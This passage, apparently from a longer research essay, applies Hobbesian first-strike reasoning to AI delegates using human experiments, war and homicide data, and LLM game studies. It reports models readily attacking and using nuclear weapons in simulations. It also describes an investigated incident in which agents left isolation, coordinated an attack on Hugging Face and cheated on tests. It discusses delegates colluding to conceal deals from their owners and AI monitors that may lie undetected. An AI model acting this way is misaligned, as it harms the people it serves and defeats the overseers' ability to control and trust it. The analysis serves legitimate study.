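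Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, when human testers could still find flaws that automated tools missed. By late 2026, leading AI systems could find flaws in real software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and by developers in the system cards they publish with new models, leave little doubt that this ability is improving quickly. The evidence about defence is thinner. The same systems can find flaws for the software's maintainers, but this protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

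Most of these tests set an AI system against a fixed target, so they are good evidence of its capability as an attacker but only weak evidence of how it would do against an equally capable defender. They do not measure whether it gains by attacking first. They also do not involve superintelligent systems, which might have found nearly every flaw or might be writing new code too fast for anyone to check.

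### Speed, secrecy and attribution

Speed matters most when a party cannot survive the first blow. A delegate that must respond to a one-second attack before it lands has to act on whatever warning it has, even a false one. But one with 50 backups can wait an hour to find out what happened. Protecting a principal takes longer because he may need several minutes to reach a shelter, however quickly his delegate thinks. A drone also takes time to arrive, though, so distance would still give people some protection, as seas and mountains have given states.

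Some software attacks also favor striking first because they depend on secrecy. An attacker cannot use a hidden flaw to deter anyone, because revealing it lets the other side repair it. The defender may also find and repair the flaw at any time. If the chance of that is 5 percent each week, the flaw will more likely than not be gone after 14 weeks. The attacker therefore has reason to use it soon, as a state does with missiles that an enemy can destroy on the ground. An attacker that expected to keep finding new flaws would be under less pressure to strike early.

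The earlier table on how many copies a neighbour keeps assumed that a surviving copy knows who struck it. Suppose instead that it has only a one-in-ten chance of identifying the attacker. A neighbour that was already planning to attack will still do so, but a peaceful one will usually not know whom to retaliate against. With 10 copies, a first strike is then justified once the chance of being attacked reaches about 16 percent, down from 65 percent. With 50 copies, the threshold falls only to 95 percent, because a strike that almost never succeeds is little use against a neighbour that is about to attack. Anonymity would also weaken the penalty that Kavka expected a striker's other neighbours to impose.

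Finding the attacker gets harder as the number of suspects grows. Suppose any of 1,000 delegates could have carried out an attack, and the traces it left had a 99 percent chance of fitting the guilty delegate and a 1 percent chance of fitting each innocent one. About ten innocent delegates would fit, so a delegate that fits would have only a 9 percent chance of being guilty. To be 99 percent sure, the victim would need evidence that fits only one innocent delegate in 100,000. Delegates built on the same model might leave similar traces, and an attacker could plant evidence against another delegate. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the political scientist Jon Lindsay's suggestion that staying anonymous may become harder, relative to tracing attacks, as both sides invest more. If he is right, attribution may also favour defenders eventually.

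### What to measure

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. For delegates, taking territory could be replaced by killing a principal or destroying every copy of his delegate. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models imply that the ratio changes with the level of spending, so it would have to be measured at several levels. Even then, it wouldn't show whether striking first is an advantage.

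A direct test of that would set two equally capable AI systems, each with a principal to protect, against each other in a simulated network. Researchers could run the same conflict many times, sometimes letting one side strike first and sometimes having both strike at once. The difference between what a side loses by waiting and what it loses by striking would estimate L − C. Repeating the test with unequal computing power would show how large a lead the stronger side needs to be safe from the weaker. Researchers could also vary the number of backups and whether they share software, and record how often outside observers identify the attacker and how often they blame somebody else.

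Researchers could roughly estimate how many flaws a piece of software has by having two existing AI systems search it independently and measuring the overlap between their findings. If each finds 50 flaws and they have 25 in common, the total is probably about 100. If they have only five in common, it is probably about 500, and the defender is far from safe. The two systems should be as different as possible, because similar systems would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

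Even good measurements might not reduce fear. Better information would have helped before the First World War, when both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, though trenches and machine guns soon gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks it would have made the 1950s more dangerous, because the nuclear powers relied on weapons that were vulnerable to a first strike and their leaders did not fully understand this. If a test showed that delegates gain a great deal by striking first, their designers would know what to fix, but until they fixed it, every delegate that knew the result would have more reason to attack.

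## Evidence from people and states

Experimenters have tested what people do when the only thing they can gain by attacking is safety. Outside the laboratory, researchers have looked for the same motive in wars between states, in murders, and in societies that had no state.

### Strike games in the laboratory

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave two players 1,500 yen and a button each. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, destroyed 1,000 yen of the other's money and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept everything. Nobody could make money by pressing, yet about half of the 32 players pressed. In another version, only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and only one of 26 such players pressed. Spite should have been at least as strong in the second version, so the difference is good evidence that most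 of those who pressed in the first version did so out of fear.

The group later repeated the experiment with 176 students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) and lowered the damage to half of a player's money. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues raised it to four-fifths. The strike game's formula gives how likely a player must think an attack is before pressing makes sense, assuming that if both players press, each is equally likely to be faster.

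| Experiment | Starting money | Loss if the other presses first | Chance of attack that justifies pressing | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | about 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | about 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
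| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the first study, players who feared an attack were right to. With half the players pressing, pressing was worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting only 1,000, though everyone would have kept 1,500 if nobody had pressed. In the 2017 experiment, the players who pressed were too afraid, since pressing was worth about 861 yen and waiting about 904.

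The 2017 experiment also shows who struck. Afterwards, the students rated how satisfied they would be with mutual peace and with a successful strike. All five who preferred a successful strike had pressed the button, as had 12 of the 14 who were indifferent, but only 17 of the 157 who preferred peace. Those 17 made up half of all the strikers, so some security-seekers do attack out of fear, but about nine in ten waited. The pattern fits the theory that fear first moves those who are almost aggressors. However, students who had struck may have adjusted their ratings to justify it, which weakens this evidence.

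Comparing these experiments can't show exactly what made people strike, because they differed in several ways. *Preemptive Strikes*, a set of studies on emotion in the same game, varied the risk of attack within an experiment and found that a higher risk led to more strikes, partly because it left players less hopeful. Panic is a poor explanation for the strikes, because Mifune and colleagues gave their players five minutes to think before the game began. Most of those who struck did so in under a second, so they had presumably decided beforehand.

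Mifune and colleagues also had some students play in groups of three, expecting players to fear groups most. But lone players facing a trio struck no more often than usual, while trios facing a lone player struck about twice as often as anyone else. The trios had more to lose in total, 1,200 yen against 400. They may also have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike. A strong delegate could likewise wrongly expect a weak neighbour to attack out of fear.

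*What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) also studied groups, and concluded from a controlled experiment that defensive intentions motivate both retaliation and preemptive attack. But fear alone may not be enough to make a group attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people facing a threatening group felt intense fear but did not attack more. In the other two, which gave groups a means of punishment or a leader, people did tend to attack preemptively. If that result holds up, an enforcer that keeps order inside a coalition of delegates could make the coalition more dangerous to outsiders.

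### Arms races and trade

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could destroy the other's savings, most of the other's future income and the other's ability to strike. They ran four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it led up to 80 percent of players to strike. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

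A sequel, *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), added weapons. In the experiment, 228 students played in pairs for 13 rounds and could buy one weapon a round for an Australian dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and ruined the other player if the striker had more weapons, or both players if they had the same number.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on weapons |
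|---|---|---|
| Both start unarmed and see each other's weapons | 13 of 29 | $7.22 |
| The same, but weapons are hidden | 3 of 29 | $7.60 |
| Weapons are visible and one player starts half a weapon ahead | 21 of 30 | $2.43 |
| The same, with a chance to trade | 7 of 26 | $3.27 |

The player with more weapons was in no immediate danger, because a weaker player who struck would ruin only himself. Striking could protect the leader only against falling behind later, so these attacks were preventive rather than preemptive. Not all of them came from fear, since three of the 13 strikes in the first version came in the last round, when the leader had nothing left to fear.

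A narrow lead was more dangerous than a wide one. In the third version, 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a weapon apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. A leader with a wide margin could more safely wait to see what the other player did. Bull's view that inequality helps keep order among states may therefore be right only when the inequality is large. The weaker player also had nothing the leader could take, which would rarely be true of a weak delegate's principal.

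Hiding the weapons prevented most attacks because nobody could be sure of winning. This is evidence that letting neighbours inspect a delegate can be dangerous, because they may learn it is easy to defeat. But the players didn't save any money, since they kept arming about as much as before.

Trade did a great deal to keep the peace. In each round, players who agreed on how to divide $7 received those shares instead of their usual earnings of $1.70 to $3.40 each. A strike ended all future deals. Nearly nine in ten deals were equal splits, so the stronger players mostly did not use their weapons to extort more. These results support Salib and Goldstein's claim that small transactions can keep the peace, although in this experiment software enforced the deals.

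*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) later tested Powell's account of preventive war, in which a declining side fights because it can't trust a rising one. In the experiment, a rising player made two offers, and its chance of winning a fight went up between them. The declining player fought less often when the rise was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself in advance. Talking and meeting repeatedly also reduced the number of wars. So people respond to a commitment they can rely on, which the case for self-binding delegates requires.

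Fear is only part of Hobbes's account, and other experimenters have let subjects steal from one another. In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, Powell and Wilson (2008) created a laboratory state of nature to see how much wealth people would produce. They also examined the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that people would unanimously agree to a contract against theft. Unanimity is hard to reach because anyone who profits from stealing can refuse.

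Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested a step on Nozick's path to a state by letting subjects pool their resources for production, plunder or defence. Forming groups did not make subjects more cooperative and may have made conflict worse. In other laboratory work, subjects without a government split into producers and predators, and the predation stopped once experimenters added a government agent tasked with helping the producers. That result supports having an enforcer, but it doesn't test Locke's worry about rulers, because the experimenters chose the agent's aim.

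### How often states strike first

Historians often explain wars by fear. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites accounts that treat fear and misperception as major causes of the First World War, the Korean War and the Iraq War. It also quotes Thucydides, who thought that Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens made war inevitable. But these are all wars that happened, so they leave out the frightened states that stayed at peace and make it hard to separate fear from ambition.

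In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found that only three were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war that Israel began against its Arab neighbours in 1967.

Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support at home and abroad, so even a frightened government often prefers to wait. For example, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that war was coming but rejected her chief of staff's request for a preemptive air strike because she feared losing American help.

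Three wars out of 67 is a small share, but working out how often frightened states attack also requires counting the times a government expected an imminent attack and held back. If governments had expected an imminent attack only ten times in all, three wars would be an alarming number, but if they had expected one 300 times, fear would hardly ever have led to an attack.

Deterrence could also explain why preemptive wars are rare. States that fear a surprise attack spend heavily on making it fail, for example by putting missiles on submarines. If this is why they rarely strike first, the record doesn't show that fear is harmless when striking first brings a large advantage, because states have reduced that advantage. Delegates could learn from how states did this, but they would not automatically be as safe.

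Leaving out preventive wars matters even more. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major wars between states since Napoleon's time, and its best estimate is that 29 percent of them, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The share ranges from 19 to 33 percent depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases, and it was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. The two counts use different lists of wars, but the gap between them is so wide that preventive wars must be much more common than preemptive ones.

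The history of war fits Hobbes better than Reiter's count of preemptive wars suggests, because what Hobbes called "anticipation" was mostly preventive. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that historians find preventive reasoning behind many decisions to fight. He argues that the main issue in such cases is power and the particular dispute is secondary. But a greedy government can also claim to fear what its neighbour will become, so a count of preventive wars probably includes some that would have happened without any fear.

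States have also passed up preventive wars when they had an overwhelming advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion among Americans to starting a war. This is one case, and there were practical obstacles too, but it shows that a state can foresee a dangerous rival without attacking it first.

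### Murder in Newark

People can be unsafe from one another even under a government. In *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, the economists O’Flaherty and Sethi (2010) studied murder in Newark, New Jersey, where some people may have had reason to kill before somebody killed them. The city's murder rate doubled between 2000 and 2006, while the national rate hardly changed. By 2006, Newark's rate was eight times the national rate.

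Most of the increase came from shootings becoming deadlier. The number of shots fired rose much more slowly. O'Flaherty and Sethi explain this with a model in which people choose their weapons and may kill preemptively. When one person becomes readier to kill, others have more reason to kill first. A small change in conditions can therefore have a large effect in places that are already violent and little effect in peaceful ones. Similarly, a small change in the first-strike advantage can tip a whole population in the strike game.

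*Homicide in black and white* (O'Flaherty and Sethi, 2010) applies the same idea to a national disparity. Black Americans are about six times as likely as white Americans to be murdered and about seven times as likely to commit murder. The paper argues that neither individual characteristics nor a culture of violence can account for this pattern, and that a satisfactory explanation must include people killing to avoid being killed.

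The Newark figures show that shootings became more lethal, which is consistent with the economists' explanation of a preemptive motive but does not prove it. A man who fears that a wounded enemy will come back for him has a reason to make sure he kills. But more powerful guns, bought for any reason, or slower medical treatment would also make shootings deadlier.

Police records do not settle the matter either. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of research by April Zeoli, a criminal justice scholar, sorts Newark homicides into gang violence, revenge, drugs, robbery, escalated disputes and violence between partners, with no separate category for fear. A killing recorded as gang violence could have been preemptive, as could one recorded as revenge if the killer expected the feud to continue. Researchers would need to know what killers believed about their victims, but killers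 have a reason to claim they were afraid.

Newark had police, courts and prisons throughout, whatever the share of killings that were preemptive. If people there did kill out of fear, the law's penalties were too uncertain or too slow to reassure them. Similarly, an authority over delegates would not reassure them unless they expected it to act in time.

### Violence in societies without a state

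Hobbes compared life with a government to life without one. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker tried to quantify the difference. Among skeletons from 21 archaeological sites, an average of about 15 percent showed signs of violent death. War caused about 14 percent of deaths on average in eight hunter-gatherer societies studied by anthropologists, and almost 25 percent in ten societies that combined hunting with gardening. Pinker attributes about 3 percent of deaths worldwide in the twentieth century to war, genocide and man-made famine.

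In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (Widerquist and McCall, 2017), the political philosopher Karl Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall dispute a premise that philosophers have based on such comparisons: that everyone who lives under a government is better off than anyone could be without one. They accept that stateless societies may have been more violent on average than modern states. But they argue that some had little violence, so a state can't be necessary to keep violence at a tolerable level.

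Much of the wider dispute is about which societies and which skeletons to count. Archaeologists have good reason to study a site where they find a massacre, so violent sites may be overrepresented. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, which makes the figures too low.

The way one averages the sites also matters. Suppose eight of the 20 skeletons at one site have fatal wounds, as do eight of the 400 at another. The average of the two percentages is 21 percent, but only 16 of the 420 people, or about 4 percent, died violently.

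The living societies raise a different problem, because anthropologists usually reached them after states had. The anthropologist Douglas Fry has objected that Paraguayan settlers committed many of the killings recorded as war deaths among the Aché of Paraguay. Those deaths are poor evidence of how often stateless people kill one another. "Stateless" also covers very different ways of life. Societies with gardens and villages have more to defend than wandering bands do, and some have chiefs with real authority.

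Pinker and his critics are partly answering different questions. An average can show that states tend to reduce violence even if some people were safer without one. A few peaceful stateless societies can refute the claim that nobody can live safely without a state, whatever the average. Delegates choosing between anarchy and a sovereign would need to know the average, and would also want to know what the peaceful societies did differently.

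Stateless societies vary as we would expect if small differences in how people judge one another's actions can separate Locke's state of nature from Hobbes's. This variation does not prove that such differences are the cause, since the societies also differed in wealth, population and customs. Death rates also do not show why people killed, because a cattle raid, a revenge killing and a preemptive attack leave the same skeletal evidence.

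### From people to delegates

Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the threshold for striking, so the fact that the students risked only a few dollars is a weak objection to applying the laboratory results to delegates. A more serious difference is that a needless strike in the laboratory cost 100 yen and hurt nobody physically. Killing an innocent neighbour would be a grave wrong and would make many enemies, so people might be much slower to do it. A delegate would be slower too if it took both into account.

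The laboratory games also leave out much of what may restrain states. The players in the strike game were anonymous and met only once, so they had no reputation to lose. Delegates would be more like states in this respect if others could trace their attacks.

States have usually had days or weeks to watch an enemy mobilise, consult their allies and consider how an attack would look to others. The low number of preemptive wars is therefore most relevant to delegates that could survive a first strike and take time to decide.

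Better reasoning could make delegates strike either more or less often than people do. In the 2017 experiment, the students who struck were too afraid, and a delegate that knew that only 19 percent of players would strike would have waited. In the first study, where about half of the players struck, the same delegate would have struck, and so would every other delegate that made the same calculation. Many of the students waited even when this kind of calculation favored striking, perhaps because they disliked hurting a stranger. A delegate would have that reluctance only if it acquired it in training, and simulations with language models offer some evidence on whether today's systems have it.

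## Evidence from AI agents

Language models have readily attacked in games without an enforcer. It is harder to tell whether they attack out of fear, because most of the experiments also gave them something to gain by attacking or told them to distrust their neighbours.

### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which models played against copies of themselves. In each period, every agent chose whether to attack or wait, without seeing the others' choices, and any attack ended the game. Peaceful games ended after ten periods, but most agents did not know this. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking an agent that waited, mutual peace, mutual attack, and waiting while another agent attacked.

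Each model played 20 games in each version. The table shows how many ended in an attack.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, told there are ten periods | Two agents who can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 |

In the basic two-agent version, 79 of the 160 agents attacked, nearly all of them in the first period. About half of the people in the first Japanese button experiment also struck, but striking a peaceful partner could only cost them money. Chupilkin's agents had a reason to attack even if they did not expect to be attacked, although an agent that expected a long peace might still have preferred to wait.

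The agents' written explanations do not separate the two motives. In one game, for example, GPT-5 wrote that attacking would bring the best outcome if the others waited and avoid the worst if they did not. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases and classed 28 percent of those in the basic version as precautionary. That is about 186 explanations, more than twice the number of attacks, so most came from agents that waited, and worrying about an attack did not reliably lead an agent to make one. Chupilkin also cautions that the models produced these explanations under instructions, so the text may not reveal why the models acted as they did.

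Adding a third agent raised the share of agents that attacked from 49 to 62 percent. Kavka expected additional neighbours to restrain an attacker because they would turn against it. Here the first attack ended the game, so the third agent gave the others one more party to fear but could not deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

Allowing messages lowered the share that attacked to 26 percent, and Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity. The timing makes this explanation doubtful. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, yet 33 of the 34 games that ended in an attack ended in the first period. Most of the drop therefore came before any agent had received reassurance. The prospect of building trust later may have made the models less likely to attack, or the mention of messages may have made the game seem friendlier.

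When the agents knew there would be ten periods, every game ended in an attack, including all 20 of Claude Sonnet's. Several models explained that both sides should attack in the last period because there is no future peace to protect. If both will attack in the tenth period, there is no peace to protect in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Two delegates might reason the same way if they knew one of them would shut down on a certain date.

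### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a more complicated conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the action could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

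Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's 21 games. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned an extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into a full exchange. Two of the three cases came from a scenario called First Strike Fear, but this does not establish that fear was responsible. The games were spread over seven scenarios, an average of three per scenario, and GPT-5.2's game in First Strike Fear also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of its games without one.

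The models could describe the danger of mutual fear but did not always avoid it. In one game, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway, because it thought backing down would encourage every rival.

Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power. However, the scenario given to the rising side already included most of the argument for acting now, which was that its opportunity might not come again. These games show that models will act on a reason for preventive attack when given one, but they are weaker evidence that models would arrive at it themselves.

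A model's behaviour in one of these studies is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games and the readiest to use nuclear weapons in Payne's. GPT-5 attacked in nearly all of Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's until it faced a deadline. Payne also describes an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which OpenAI's models were highly cooperative. The model versions differed, which may explain some of the variation. Still, a delegate that knew its neighbour's model had been peaceful in property disputes could have inferred little about how that model would behave in a crisis.

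Wargame studies from 2024 had already found that language models tended to escalate. According to Payne, one of these studies found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how researchers framed the scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's simulations were all in English and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more restrained.

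### Submitting to a ruler

Researchers have also built artificial societies in which agents can acquire a sovereign. *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis by Long (2019), makes an early case for applying Hobbes to machines, using agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Long treated fear and greed as separate reasons why agents fail to cooperate. He let his agents take account of how the others were learning and vote by majority, which led to a sovereign that changed their rewards. He reports that they then learned to cooperate. A sovereign that directly changes rewards serves the same purpose as the expected penalty in the strike game, except that its subjects cannot evade it.

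Language models made it possible to simulate a richer society. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated one with nine GPT-3.5 agents. Each began with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. The agents had numerical scores for aggressiveness, covetousness and strength. Their prompts also described a need to survive, a desire for pleasure and peace, and a hope for social status. Each agent normally remembered the last 30 events it had taken part in.

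Every day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The other agent could accept or refuse a trade, and could fight back or concede in a robbery attempt. Conceding made it a permanent subordinate of the robber, who was supposed to protect it. If the robber later submitted to another agent, its subordinates came under that agent too.

Dai and colleagues set three criteria for a Hobbesian commonwealth. The agents had to rob each other often at first, submit to one another until a single agent ruled, and then live more peacefully. All four runs with the standard settings ended under one ruler, in one case on day 21. The table gives the averages for 85 runs, including those with other settings.

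| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades that the target accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Scarcity can hardly have caused the initial conflict, so this evidence supports Hobbes less strongly than it appears to. A day's harvest was the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with ten units of land could expect to harvest five units of food a day and needed only one. It would harvest less than it needed on about one day in ten, but it had a reserve from the start, so everyone could have lived by farming.

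The prompts explain the robbery better. They described each agent as self-centred, unrestrained by ethical considerations, and able to gain food by robbing in the beginning. Agents with less than one unit of food were told to rob, although farming would usually have fed them. Dai and colleagues also restricted the model to its more likely responses, and at one value of this setting the agents only robbed and resisted. So robbery seems to have been GPT-3.5's most natural response to these instructions. Changing the scores for aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference, perhaps because the surrounding wording mattered more.

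The prompts also told agents to be suspicious of one another, but they had little reason to strike first for safety. Robbing a neighbour did not disarm it, because the victim lost some food or land and could rob the robber the next day. The agents were also nearly equal in a fight. An agent with a typical strength advantage of 0.2 won only 55 percent of the time. In Hobbes's terms, the agents fought mostly from competition and glory, and hardly at all from diffidence.

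Fear had a clearer role in submission. The prompt told agents to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, so an agent needed to remember its defeats. When Dai and colleagues cut memory to a single day, a ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and in some cases none did. Changing the number of agents to five or 15 did not strongly affect their behavior. The ruler resembles Hobbes's sovereign by conquest more than one created by a covenant among equals.

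The rules also made a single ruler likely. Submission was permanent, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise, and continued robbery tended to bring everyone under one superior. The rules then helped produce the peace, because subordinates could not resist a superior and the prompt listed only superiors and independent agents as possible targets, not fellow subordinates. The ruler had no action for punishing a robber. *Artificial Leviathan* shows what happens when agents cannot leave a hierarchy or rob fellow subordinates, but it does not test whether a ruler could keep the peace by its own power.

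Agents did not become noticeably more trusting in trade either. They made more offers under a ruler, but their neighbours accepted about 30 percent of them, compared with 33 percent before.

### Agents that cooperated

In the summer of 2026, AI agents interacted without supervision outside a game. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how agents at OpenAI came to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

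The agents used a message board to organise, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. About 700 agents joined the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests, and that some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. One agent wrote that it should obey the collective, stalled, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

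These agents coordinated and did not fight, but they came from one company and had similar tasks, rather than serving rival principals, so they had little to quarrel over. They were closer to Hobbes's bees and ants than to people competing for the same land. The incident does show that agents can quickly form a hierarchy without anyone designing it.

AI delegates might also keep the peace by colluding against the people they serve, a danger almost opposite to the one Hobbes described. Two delegates could settle a boundary dispute by agreeing to conceal part of the deal from both owners, and each owner would see only a quick, friendly settlement. A low rate of attack is therefore weak evidence that delegates are loyal.

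Collusion would also make enforcement harder if the enforcer were built on the same models as the agents it policed. METR's investigators had too many records to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but, as Mother Jones reports, were not confident they would have detected any.

### A more informative experiment

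To find out whether fear makes AI agents attack, researchers would have to remove the other motives. They could make peace better for every agent than a successful attack, describe the actions in neutral words and leave suspicion out of the prompt. They could compare the first example of the strike game, where a 5 percent chance of attack justifies striking, with the version that has almost no first-strike advantage, where the threshold is 67 percent. Agents that attacked equally often in both would probably not be attacking out of fear. As a further check, researchers could use a version in which only one agent can strike, as they did with human players.

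Researchers would need to test transparency in at least two separate ways, because seeing a neighbour's intentions may calm an agent, while seeing its weaknesses may tempt the agent to attack. One test could let each agent read the other's instructions, and another could show it only how well the other is defended. Researchers could then let agents show false instructions, to find out how much of the benefit of reading instructions depends on agents being able to check them.

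An enforcer could impose a fixed penalty on any agent that attacked another that was waiting. Researchers could tell only one side about the penalty to measure how much it reduces the temptation to attack, and tell both sides to measure how much more it helps when each knows that the other faces it. If the enforcer were itself an AI agent that could take the others' property, researchers could also measure how often it abused its power.

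The agents should also serve different principals. Researchers could compare agents working for one person with agents working for two people who want the same thing, using both identical and different models. They would need to count attacks and any secret deals the agents made against their principals. If agents with rival principals still formed a common organisation, collusion would be the more urgent problem. If they split up and began to arm, Hobbes's argument would apply much more directly.

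All of this would take more runs than the existing studies used. In Chupilkin's basic version, all 40 Claude Sonnet agents waited throughout. If the agents chose independently, that result is compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 7 percent, enough to justify a first strike in the example above. A neighbour would have to see about 60 agents in a row wait before it could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 5 percent, and it would still have to assume that the agents behave the same way outside the test.
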